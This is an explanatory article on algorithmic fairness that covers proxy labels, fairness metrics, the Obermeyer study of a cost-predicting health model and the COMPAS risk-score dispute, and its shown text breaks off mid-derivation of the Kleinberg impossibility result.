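# How predictive models reproduce social inequality, and why finding it takes knowledge of context

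## What a predictive model is and how its fairness is measured

A predictive model is a formula, usually learned from past records, that gives each person a score for something not yet known about them, such as whether they will need hospital care, default on a loan or commit another offence, or whether they have made a mistake on a benefit form. Hospitals, banks, courts, welfare agencies and employers use these scores to decide whom to treat, lend to, detain, investigate or interview. Models appeal to them because a formula applies the same rule to everyone and can draw on far more cases than any official can remember. But some of these models have reproduced existing inequalities, including models that had no information about race, sex or nationality.

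In the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants wrote a computer program to sort them, modeled on its own past admissions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, reports that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff whose decisions it copied had done so. Research on such cases is now called algorithmic fairness or algorithmic bias. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the academic field to the late 1990s and lists a 2016 investigation by the newsroom ProPublica into a criminal risk score among the events that brought it to public attention.

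### How a model is built, and where inequality gets in

Suppose a welfare office wants to check fewer applications and still catch most of those with mistakes. Its developers start by choosing a label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict. The office wants to know who made a mistake, but its files show whom an investigator judged to have made one. That judgment is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give other common examples, such as using arrests as a proxy for crime, or painkiller prescriptions as a proxy for pain. A label can disadvantage a group even when every record is accurate. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average,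 and so arrive late more often, they will score badly however well they do the job.

The developers then gather past records, which depend on whom people chose to monitor. Suresh and Guttag point out that if a factory monitors one group of workers more closely, it will record more errors in that group, and the record then seems to justify the monitoring. Other outcomes are missing because they can't be observed. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have offended if released, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Developers usually train the model on the people who were released or got the loan, then apply it to everyone. The same paper adds that some immigrant communities have historically lent money informally, so a bank's files understate how reliably their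 members repay.

Features are the information about a person that a model uses as input. A model can be unfair because of the features developers leave out. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, says that employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university because it is free to look up, although it may reveal little about skill. Members of some protected groups graduate from those universities less often, so employers are more likely to overlook the able people among them. Including a feature can also cause unfairness. The same testimony describes Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit. Evolv found that distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race, while other companies kept it.

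Training is the step in which a computer adjusts the formula until its scores match the labels in the past records as closely as possible. Training uses any pattern that improves the match, whatever produced the pattern. Because it reduces the total error across all records, a small group has little effect on the formula. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex. A single formula for all patients may work well only for the majority, or may not work well for any group.

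A popular remedy is to collect more records from the under-represented group, but whether this works depends on what went wrong. Suresh and Guttag contrast two cases. A smile detector failed on women because it was trained on too few photographs of them, and adding more fixed it. A hiring model was trained on managers' ratings, and adding more ratings of women did not help because the ratings themselves were the problem. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested such problems on five tabular datasets and two of medical images. They damaged the training data in controlled ways: deleting some or all of the disadvantaged group's records, switching some of its favourable labels to unfavourable, and strengthening or weakening proxies, the features that reveal group membership. They then tested the models on undamaged data. Missing records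 did less harm than the literature had suggested, and wrong labels combined with strong proxies could do far more. However, they treated the undamaged labels as correct, which is doubtful for at least one of the datasets, a set of US criminal records with reoffending as its label.

To turn scores into decisions, the office sets a threshold and flags anyone who scores above it. A lower threshold catches more mistakes but also flags more people who made none, so the office has to judge whether missing a mistake is worse than wrongly flagging a person. Suresh and Guttag observe that in predictive policing, the police may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while residents may care most about avoiding false alarms. Even a single threshold for everyone can flag one group more often if that group's scores are higher for any of the reasons above.

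Finally, someone acts on the flag. The action may be a nurse's phone call or an investigator's home visit, so a wrongful flag wastes a little effort in the first case and intrudes on someone in the second. Officials may defer to the score because a computer produced it, which researchers call automation bias. They may also use it for a purpose the developers never tested, such as using a forecast of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. The range of available actions is also a choice. Mitchell and colleagues note that limiting a court's options to release, bail and detention leaves out text-message reminders and help with transport. What the office finds when it acts goes into its files, and the next model may learn from them.

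### Why deleting race or sex does not remove it

Withholding race, sex or nationality from a model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails as a safeguard because other features carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Features that each reveal little can together reveal a person's group. Ceccon and colleagues measure this by training a second model to predict each person's group from all the remaining features. If its predictions are accurate, those features still contain information about the group.

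A model can score two groups very differently even without a group column in its data. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter for the Stanford University course MS&E 125, illustrates this with a simulation of 5,000 people in two groups. Each person has an underlying ability to repay a loan and a ZIP-code-like feature that reflects both ability and group. A model using group, ability and ZIP code predicts average repayment rates 10.5 percentage points apart. A model using only ZIP code predicts rates 14.7 points apart. The chapter attributes the wider gap to removing the group column, but the second model also lacks the ability variable. A model that kept ability and dropped only group would probably have shown a narrower gap than the first model.

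Deleting the proxies too is hard, because many of them are also relevant to the outcome. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* cites a strict definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with the group. Commuting distance would probably not qualify, since a long journey is itself a reason to quit. Most of the literature uses a wider definition, under which any feature that correlates with group membership is a proxy. A developer who removes all of these may have little left to predict with. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious point at which a correlation becomes worrying, or at which a feature is relevant enough to excuse it.

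### Counting the errors

Measuring a model's fairness requires looking at its results, because the list of inputs shows so little about it. A yes-or-no flag and a yes-or-no outcome can combine in four ways, and a table of the four is called a confusion matrix. In an invented example, a welfare office scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and afterwards checks every application, flagged or not. It finds mistakes in 200 applications from group A and 400 from group B. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome recorded by the label, is therefore 20% in group A and 40% in group B.

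| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): flagged, mistake found | 120 | 240 |
| False positives (FP): flagged, no mistake | 80 | 160 |
| False negatives (FN): not flagged, mistake found | 80 | 160 |
| True negatives (TN): not flagged, no mistake | 720 | 440 |

Each of the usual fairness measures divides some of these cells by others, and then compares the two groups.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
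|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 26.7% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 40% | 40% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone in the group | 8% | 16% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |

Demographic parity requires the same flag rate for each group. The model fails this condition because it flags group B twice as often. The measure doesn't take into account whether the flags were right, which is a drawback when the label used to check them is reliable. Mitchell and colleagues argue for using it because the label may be unreliable and because a difference between groups may be real and still unjust.

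The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. Here, those people are the applicants who made no mistake, and they are more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation in group B as in group A. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. In each group, it misses 40% of the applicants who made a mistake. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and equal precision across groups is called predictive parity. Some writers instead report the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who do not have the outcome, which is 40% in both groups here.

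So the office can truthfully defend its model by saying that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, and a blameless applicant in group B can just as truthfully complain that the error rates are unequal. Mitchell and colleagues connect these positions to two points of view. An official deciding whom to check knows the flag but not yet the outcome, so precision is the natural measure. The people being assessed compare themselves with others who behaved the same way, so the error rates matter more to them. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model with equal precision cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. This result became famous in the argument over the COMPAS criminal risk score.

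The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the whole group, while the false positive rate divides that number by only the blameless people in the group. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city of Amsterdam preferred the share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. The two figures can differ widely. In a group of 1,000 where only 50 people are blameless and the office flags 45 of them, the false positive share is 4.5% and the false positive rate is 90%.

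All of these measures depend on the threshold. Calibration concerns the scores themselves. It is the condition that a given score corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. For every score *s*:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{group A}) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{score}=s,\ \text{group B})$$

Suppose the invented model gives only three scores, and the office flags everyone who gets 0.6.

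| Score | Group A: people (with a mistake) | Group B: people (with a mistake) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 (120) | 400 (240) |
| 0.3 | 160 (48) | 520 (156) |
| 0.05 | 640 (32) | 80 (4) |

The model is calibrated, meaning that each score corresponds to the same frequency of mistakes in both groups. For instance, 30% of the people who score 0.3 made a mistake in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why a calibrated score need not have equal precision in both groups at every threshold, although the Stanford chapter states that it does. If the office lowers its threshold to include the people who score 0.3, it flags 360 people in group A, of whom 168 made a mistake, and 920 in group B, of whom 396 did. Precision is then 46.7% in group A and 43.0% in group B, because a larger share of the people flagged in group B score 0.3.

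Real groups are often much smaller than 1,000, especially when an auditor looks at subgroups such as older women of one nationality. If a subgroup includes 20 blameless people, one more wrongful flag raises its false positive rate by five percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) finds that standard checks apply the same fixed cut-off to small and large groups, so they often report violations in small groups that are only noise and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes using statistical tests that adapt to group size and, for the smallest groups, acknowledging that the data cannot settle whether there is a violation.

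### Three ways of correcting a model

Debiasing means changing the data, the training or the thresholds to improve a chosen fairness measure. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives examples of each. Developers can change the data before training, for example by giving some records more weight than others or by altering labels. They can change the training, for example by adding a second model that predicts a person's group from the first model's output, and adjusting the first until those predictions fail. They can also leave the model as it is and change the thresholds, setting a different one for each group if necessary.

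Improving one measure usually worsens another. If the invented office, still flagging only at 0.6, checks a random half of the 400 flagged people in group B, then on average the group's flag rate falls to 20% and its false positive share to 8%, both equal to group A's, and precision stays at 60%. But the office now misses 70% of the mistakes in group B, up from 40%. Such adjustments also don't show whether the label was sensible. Suresh and Guttag similarly point out that collecting more data helps only if the labels and features were sound to begin with.

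### Bias, unequal outcomes and unlawful discrimination

People use the word "bias" for at least three different things, and much of the argument about predictive models comes from confusing them. Statistical bias, as Mitchell and colleagues use the term, is a systematic mismatch between the records and the world as it is. An unequal outcome is a difference in how groups fare, such as the flag rates of 20% and 40%. It can arise even from perfect records, because the world they describe is unequal. Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion, and neither a skewed dataset nor an unequal outcome is enough to establish it.

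Indirect discrimination is the legal idea that matters most for predictive models. It occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The nearest US equivalent is disparate impact. In an employment claim, as Barocas and Selbst describe it, the claimant shows a disproportionate effect, the employer may reply that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, and the claimant may answer with a less discriminatory alternative. Under US guidelines from 1978, a first screen is whether each group's selection rate is at least four-fifths of the highest group's. If escaping a check counts as being selected, the rates in the invented example are 80% for group A and 60% for group B. The ratio is 75%, just short of four-fifths, which would raise the question of justification without answering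 it. Barocas and Selbst worry most about models that are "too good". An accurate prediction that rests on a proxy is hard to challenge, because the employer can cite its accuracy as a defence.

Most statutes protect a list of characteristics such as skin colour or sex. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that a model that sorts people by a new category unrelated to the list may deepen social inequality and still be lawful. He uses "discrimination" for what is objectionable or illegal, and "differentiation" for the neutral act of telling people apart.

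Which of these descriptions fits a real model often depends on facts outside the dataset. Suppose the people who checked the invented applications had read group B's bank statements line by line but only skimmed group A's. Group A might then also have made 400 mistakes, half undiscovered, and the checking would have produced the difference in base rates. Both tables would be unchanged. Somebody who had worked in the office would know, and so might applicants who had compared their letters. This is contextual knowledge, which covers how records came about, what a feature means in people's lives and what a decision does to them.

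Civil-society organisations are one place to look for it. These are bodies independent of government and business, such as charities, campaign groups, unions, legal-aid groups, and non-profit newsrooms like ProPublica and Lighthouse Reports. Universities and state inspectors, such as data-protection authorities, do not count, even when they examine the same model and reach the same finding.

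## A US health-care model that predicted cost instead of need

Many US hospitals run care-management programmes for patients with complex illnesses, providing nurses to coordinate their treatment and more access to primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use predictive models to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such models to about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used models and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The model was not given patients' race, and it predicted costs almost equally well for both groups.

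The study did not name the model. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), it was Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sells to hospitals.

### How the hospital chose patients

Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. Patients had reported their race to the hospital, and anyone who identified as Black counted as Black.

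The model scored each patient once a year. Its features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors, who received background information and decided whether each patient would benefit.

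The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but no record contains this information, because nobody can observe the same patient's health both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Insurance claims don't record need either, so the developers trained the model to predict a proxy for it, the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

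### From lower spending to lower scores

Spending was a poor proxy for need because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When they compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

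Everyone in the sample was insured, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. The paper suggests that poverty is one cause, because patients may have no transport to a clinic or be unable to leave work or children. Another possible cause is patients' relationship with doctors. The paper cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. It also cites research on how doctors perceive Black patients' pain differently, and on mistrust that some studies trace to Tuskegee, where US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated.

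Two patients might have the same four chronic conditions, but last year one saw several specialists and had an operation, while the other missed appointments because they had no ride. The second patient's claims show fewer procedures and lower costs, both of which predict lower spending next year, so the model gives that patient a lower score. The score may well forecast spending correctly, but the second patient is just as ill and would have to be sicker to score as high as the first.

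At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. In laboratory tests and clinic measurements, Black patients also had worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher. The paper's calculations, based on earlier trials and long-term studies, link gaps of this size to differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c.

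A simulation estimated how many Black patients the model had passed over. It replaced white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Why the usual tests would have found little wrong

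Calibration is a natural test for this model. The authors tested it against spending, the model's own label. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The differences are only 3% to 4%, so the model was close to calibrated. They had begun with the same comparison for health, where the two groups differed clearly. If *R* is the score, *C* the next year's cost and *H* the number of chronic conditions, they found that on average:

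$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}] \quad \text{but} \quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Both lines of evidence come from the same scores and the same patients. Checking the scores against cost cannot show that cost understates Black patients' needs, because the costs used in the check understate them too. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, since even a perfect forecast would reproduce the gap in spending.

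A check for demographic parity, which compares selection rates between groups, would have been even more misleading, because by that measure the model seems to favour Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample's yearly records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the model selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20 for white patients, and equalising the selection rates would have taken places away from them.

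To see the problem, someone had to know that the programme existed to help sick people, that the score was a forecast of spending, and that Black patients receive less care when equally ill. Researchers had documented the spending gap for at least two decades, but the fact that the score predicted spending was easier to overlook. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes an analyst whose colleague calls such a model a "risk engine" that predicts risk. The analyst learns that it predicts costs only by reading the developer's promotional material.

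Checking health as a second outcome also required data that outsiders rarely get. The researchers had the model's scores and inputs, along with the same patients' insurance claims, diagnoses, laboratory results and race. They worked at universities and depended on the hospital's cooperation. Because commercial models are usually proprietary and medical records are confidential, they could publish only a synthetic version of the dataset.

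### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None used race. The researchers tested each model on patients they had held back from training, and looked at who scored at or above the 97th percentile.

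| Label | Share of all costs among those selected | Share of all active chronic conditions among those selected | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label but predicted the other outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of those selected, to 26.7%. That is still well short of the 46.5% in the simulated swap, which used patients' recorded conditions to equalise illness at the margin. A model has to predict illness from the previous year's claims, so the lower figure is a better guide to what a new label would achieve.

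After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained the model on a new label that combined health with cost, leaving the features and the training process unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the trial judged the model on a measure of health. The new model was still experimental, and the researchers hoped to build it into a later version of the product.

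Their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* compares a model's "ideal target", what it should predict, with the label it actually predicts. Sometimes the label is right but the model predicts it badly for one group. The *Playbook* gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin and performs poorly in Black patients. Routine accuracy checks can reveal this kind of failure but not a wrong label. The *Playbook* reports that wrong labels are far more common, and they also affect models that use arrests as a measure of crime. It advises organisations to list every model they use, write down its ideal target and retrain it on a closer label. If no such label exists, it advises them to collect new data or consider stopping the model. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) likewise argues that a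 mismeasured label is harder to detect than other sources of bias.

Part of the comparison can be automated. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) introduces AEquity, a measure that compares groups within a dataset. AEquity differed significantly between Black and white patients at high risk when the researchers defined risk by predicted total cost. This difference disappeared when they used predicted chronic conditions instead, although a difference remained among low-risk patients whichever label they used. AEquity can help a developer choose between labels, but somebody still has to propose chronic conditions as an alternative to cost.

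When cost is the only label available, developers may do better with fewer features. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisits the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, and judges models by whether they identify patients who will have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Leaving out some features can make the selection both more accurate and more equitable, because a feature that captures access to care can improve a forecast of spending while making the score a worse guide to illness.

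### Objections to the study

UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. That is true and compatible with all the study's findings. The dispute is over using a cost forecast to decide who needs care. New York's health commissioner and financial regulator sided with the researchers and told the company to show that the model was not discriminatory or stop using it.

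Even a hospital that cared only about money would have reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues set out a better defence of predicting total cost, which is that the programme exists partly to save money and the patients who will cost most may offer the largest savings. They answer that care management does not reduce spending overall. It mainly prevents the crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. In their experiment, a model that predicted avoidable cost selected a group that was 21% Black.

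Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because hospitals are meant to combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. But the hospital's data give little sign that doctors made up for the model's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which clinic a patient attended, so these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgment.

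The study's measure of need is also open to question, because a count of chronic conditions depends on doctors having diagnosed them. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) demonstrates the problem with a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. Checked against a label that also included blood-test results, the model underestimated the risk in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race and ethnicity were among its features. So replacing cost with recorded conditions may still leave out people who seldom see a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, however, the study's main finding would be stronger, because the true gap would be wider than 4.8 conditions to 3.8.

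The sickest patients may not be the ones the programme would help most. The study shows who was ill at a given score, but it does not estimate how much any patient would have benefited from joining.

### Health models since 2019

Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate's finance committee, in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased models were still in use and that developers still sold cost predictors as predictors of "health needs". He proposed that public insurance programmes pay for a model only if its developers state plainly what it predicts and tests on independent data show that it is accurate for each protected group. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers such tests free of charge.

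Models are still often trained to predict spending or service use. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* (2026) presents Norwegian models that identify people likely to have high costs, and proposes using them to target prevention in publicly funded health systems. Public funding removes some barriers to care, but a patient who cannot get to a clinic, or distrusts doctors, will still cost less than an equally ill patient without these barriers.

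At the University of California, Davis, a care-management model predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model*, explain that the health system chose this outcome in advance because it needed to reduce such visits. They tested the model on 114,311 patients. At the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic patients were more likely to be hospitalised than white patients, and people from the least healthy neighbourhoods were more likely to be hospitalised than those from the healthiest. The model therefore underestimated these groups' risk relative to the others, even for the outcome it was designed to predict. Yet at the threshold for outreach, it identified 51% of the Black patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay, 39% of the white patients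 and 35% of the Hispanic patients. The team also asked patients about the programme, and some said that other demands on their time made it hard to answer the phone. Staff began calling at different times to address this problem, which changing the model could not have solved.

Kitchen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Models to Predict Care Utilization Using Machine Learning*, tested new training methods for the Johns Hopkins ACG System, a long-established commercial tool. Their models predicted which of 350,463 patients would be hospitalized or fall in the top 5% for cost. The researchers say these outcomes are also informative about clinical risk in general. They left the models' fairness for later work, which will need better records because 47.6% of the patients had no race or ethnicity on file.

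## COMPAS and the dispute over criminal risk scores

Courts, probation services and prisons in the United States use predictive models to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called equivant. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims can be true, and researchers soon proved that no realistic score could fully meet both standards while the groups' re-arrest rates differed. Both sides also measured reoffending by new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on offending.

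### How courts use COMPAS

COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or staff answer from criminal records. They cover criminal history and personal circumstances, such as whether a parent has been in prison, but none is about race. The score for general reoffending runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The company has told journalists that the formula includes education and employment, but keeps the calculations secret.

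Officials use the score at several stages. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin courts also used it in sentencing, which Eric Loomis, a defendant charged over a drive-by shooting, challenged before the state's Supreme Court. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that judges may consider COMPAS but may not let it determine how severe a sentence is, and that they should explain that it is only one of many factors.

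The court also accepted that the test takes account of gender, and a statistical case supports this. Broward County did not use the separate version that Northpointe offers for women. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 47.5% of women rated high risk there reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. An official who treated the two ratings as equivalent would have overestimated the women's risk.

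### ProPublica's analysis

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with the case of Brisha Borden. Police arrested her at 18 after she and a friend tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together. COMPAS rated her high risk, but two years later she had no new charges.

To find out how common such errors were, the reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 of these matches and found that 3.75% were wrong. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period Northpointe used in its guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count.

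For the error rates, ProPublica used 7,214 people and treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. Its published counts give these results:

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flag rate (score of 5 or more) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
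| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS flagged 45% of the Black defendants who had no new arrest as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who had none. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, it failed to flag 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants.

The gap in false positive rates remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, instead of the 5 or more that critics said was too low. The rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a smaller gap in percentage points but a larger ratio. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times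 as high.

The effect of a false positive depends on how a court uses the flag. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which everyone flagged gets a longer penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added a year in jail, the Broward rates would mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended spent about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than their white counterparts. Where a flag brings help, as in the hospital programme, the same difference in error rates would have a quite different effect.

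### Northpointe's reply and an error in the data

Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure, because a judge needs to know how often a flag proves right. Among defendants flagged as higher risk, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the flag was wrong slightly more often for white defendants. Among those rated low risk, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants did have a new arrest. Northpointe concluded that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity.

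Other critics tested calibration. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) found that people with the same score were re-arrested at about the same rate in both groups, and Chouldechova got the same result. Each side had picked a measure that suited its concerns. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* notes that governments often prefer measures of a model's reliability, while civil-rights groups tend to prefer measures of who bears the burden. The same conflict came up when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare model.

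In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates on which defendants were assessed and found a mistake that both sides had missed. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed these people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

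Removing the extra people lowers the base rate to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Precision falls to 55% and 49%, so about half the flags in each group were wrong. The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. Barenstein therefore found that ProPublica's main result still held. The correction undermines Northpointe's figures more, since they came from the same faulty data and made the flags look more reliable than they were.

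### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that base rate, precision and the two error rates are tied together by a single equation. It takes a few lines to derive. Consider a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write PPV for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. There are *pN* people with the outcome, and the model flags all of them except the share it misses:

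$$\text{TP} = pN(1-\text{FNR})$$

Precision is TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging this gives the number of false positives:

$$\text{FP} = \text{TP}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

The false positive rate divides FP by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome, so:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

With ProPublica's original counts, the equation gives:

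$$\text{Black defendants: } 1.059 \times 0.588 \times 0.720 = 0.448$$

$$\text{White defendants: } 0.649 \times 0.691 \times 0.523 = 0.235$$

The first number in each line is the odds of a new arrest, which no choice of threshold can change. If Northpointe had made precision exactly 60% and the false negative rate exactly 40% in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 42.4% for Black defendants and 26.0% for white defendants, purely because the base rates differ. The false positive rates would be equal only if the flag were never wrong, in which case both would be zero.

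A developer can still choose which equality to give up. They could keep precision equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then miss around 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%. They could also equalise both error rates and let precision differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be the better choice in some cases. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, precision would be 68% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants. One way to equalise the error rates is to set a different threshold for each group, but then two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.

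In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They treat each score as a probability and set three conditions. The score should be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't have it. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

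The reason is short. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate *p*, so for each group:

$$p = py + (1-p)x \quad\text{or}\quad p(1-y) = (1-p)x$$

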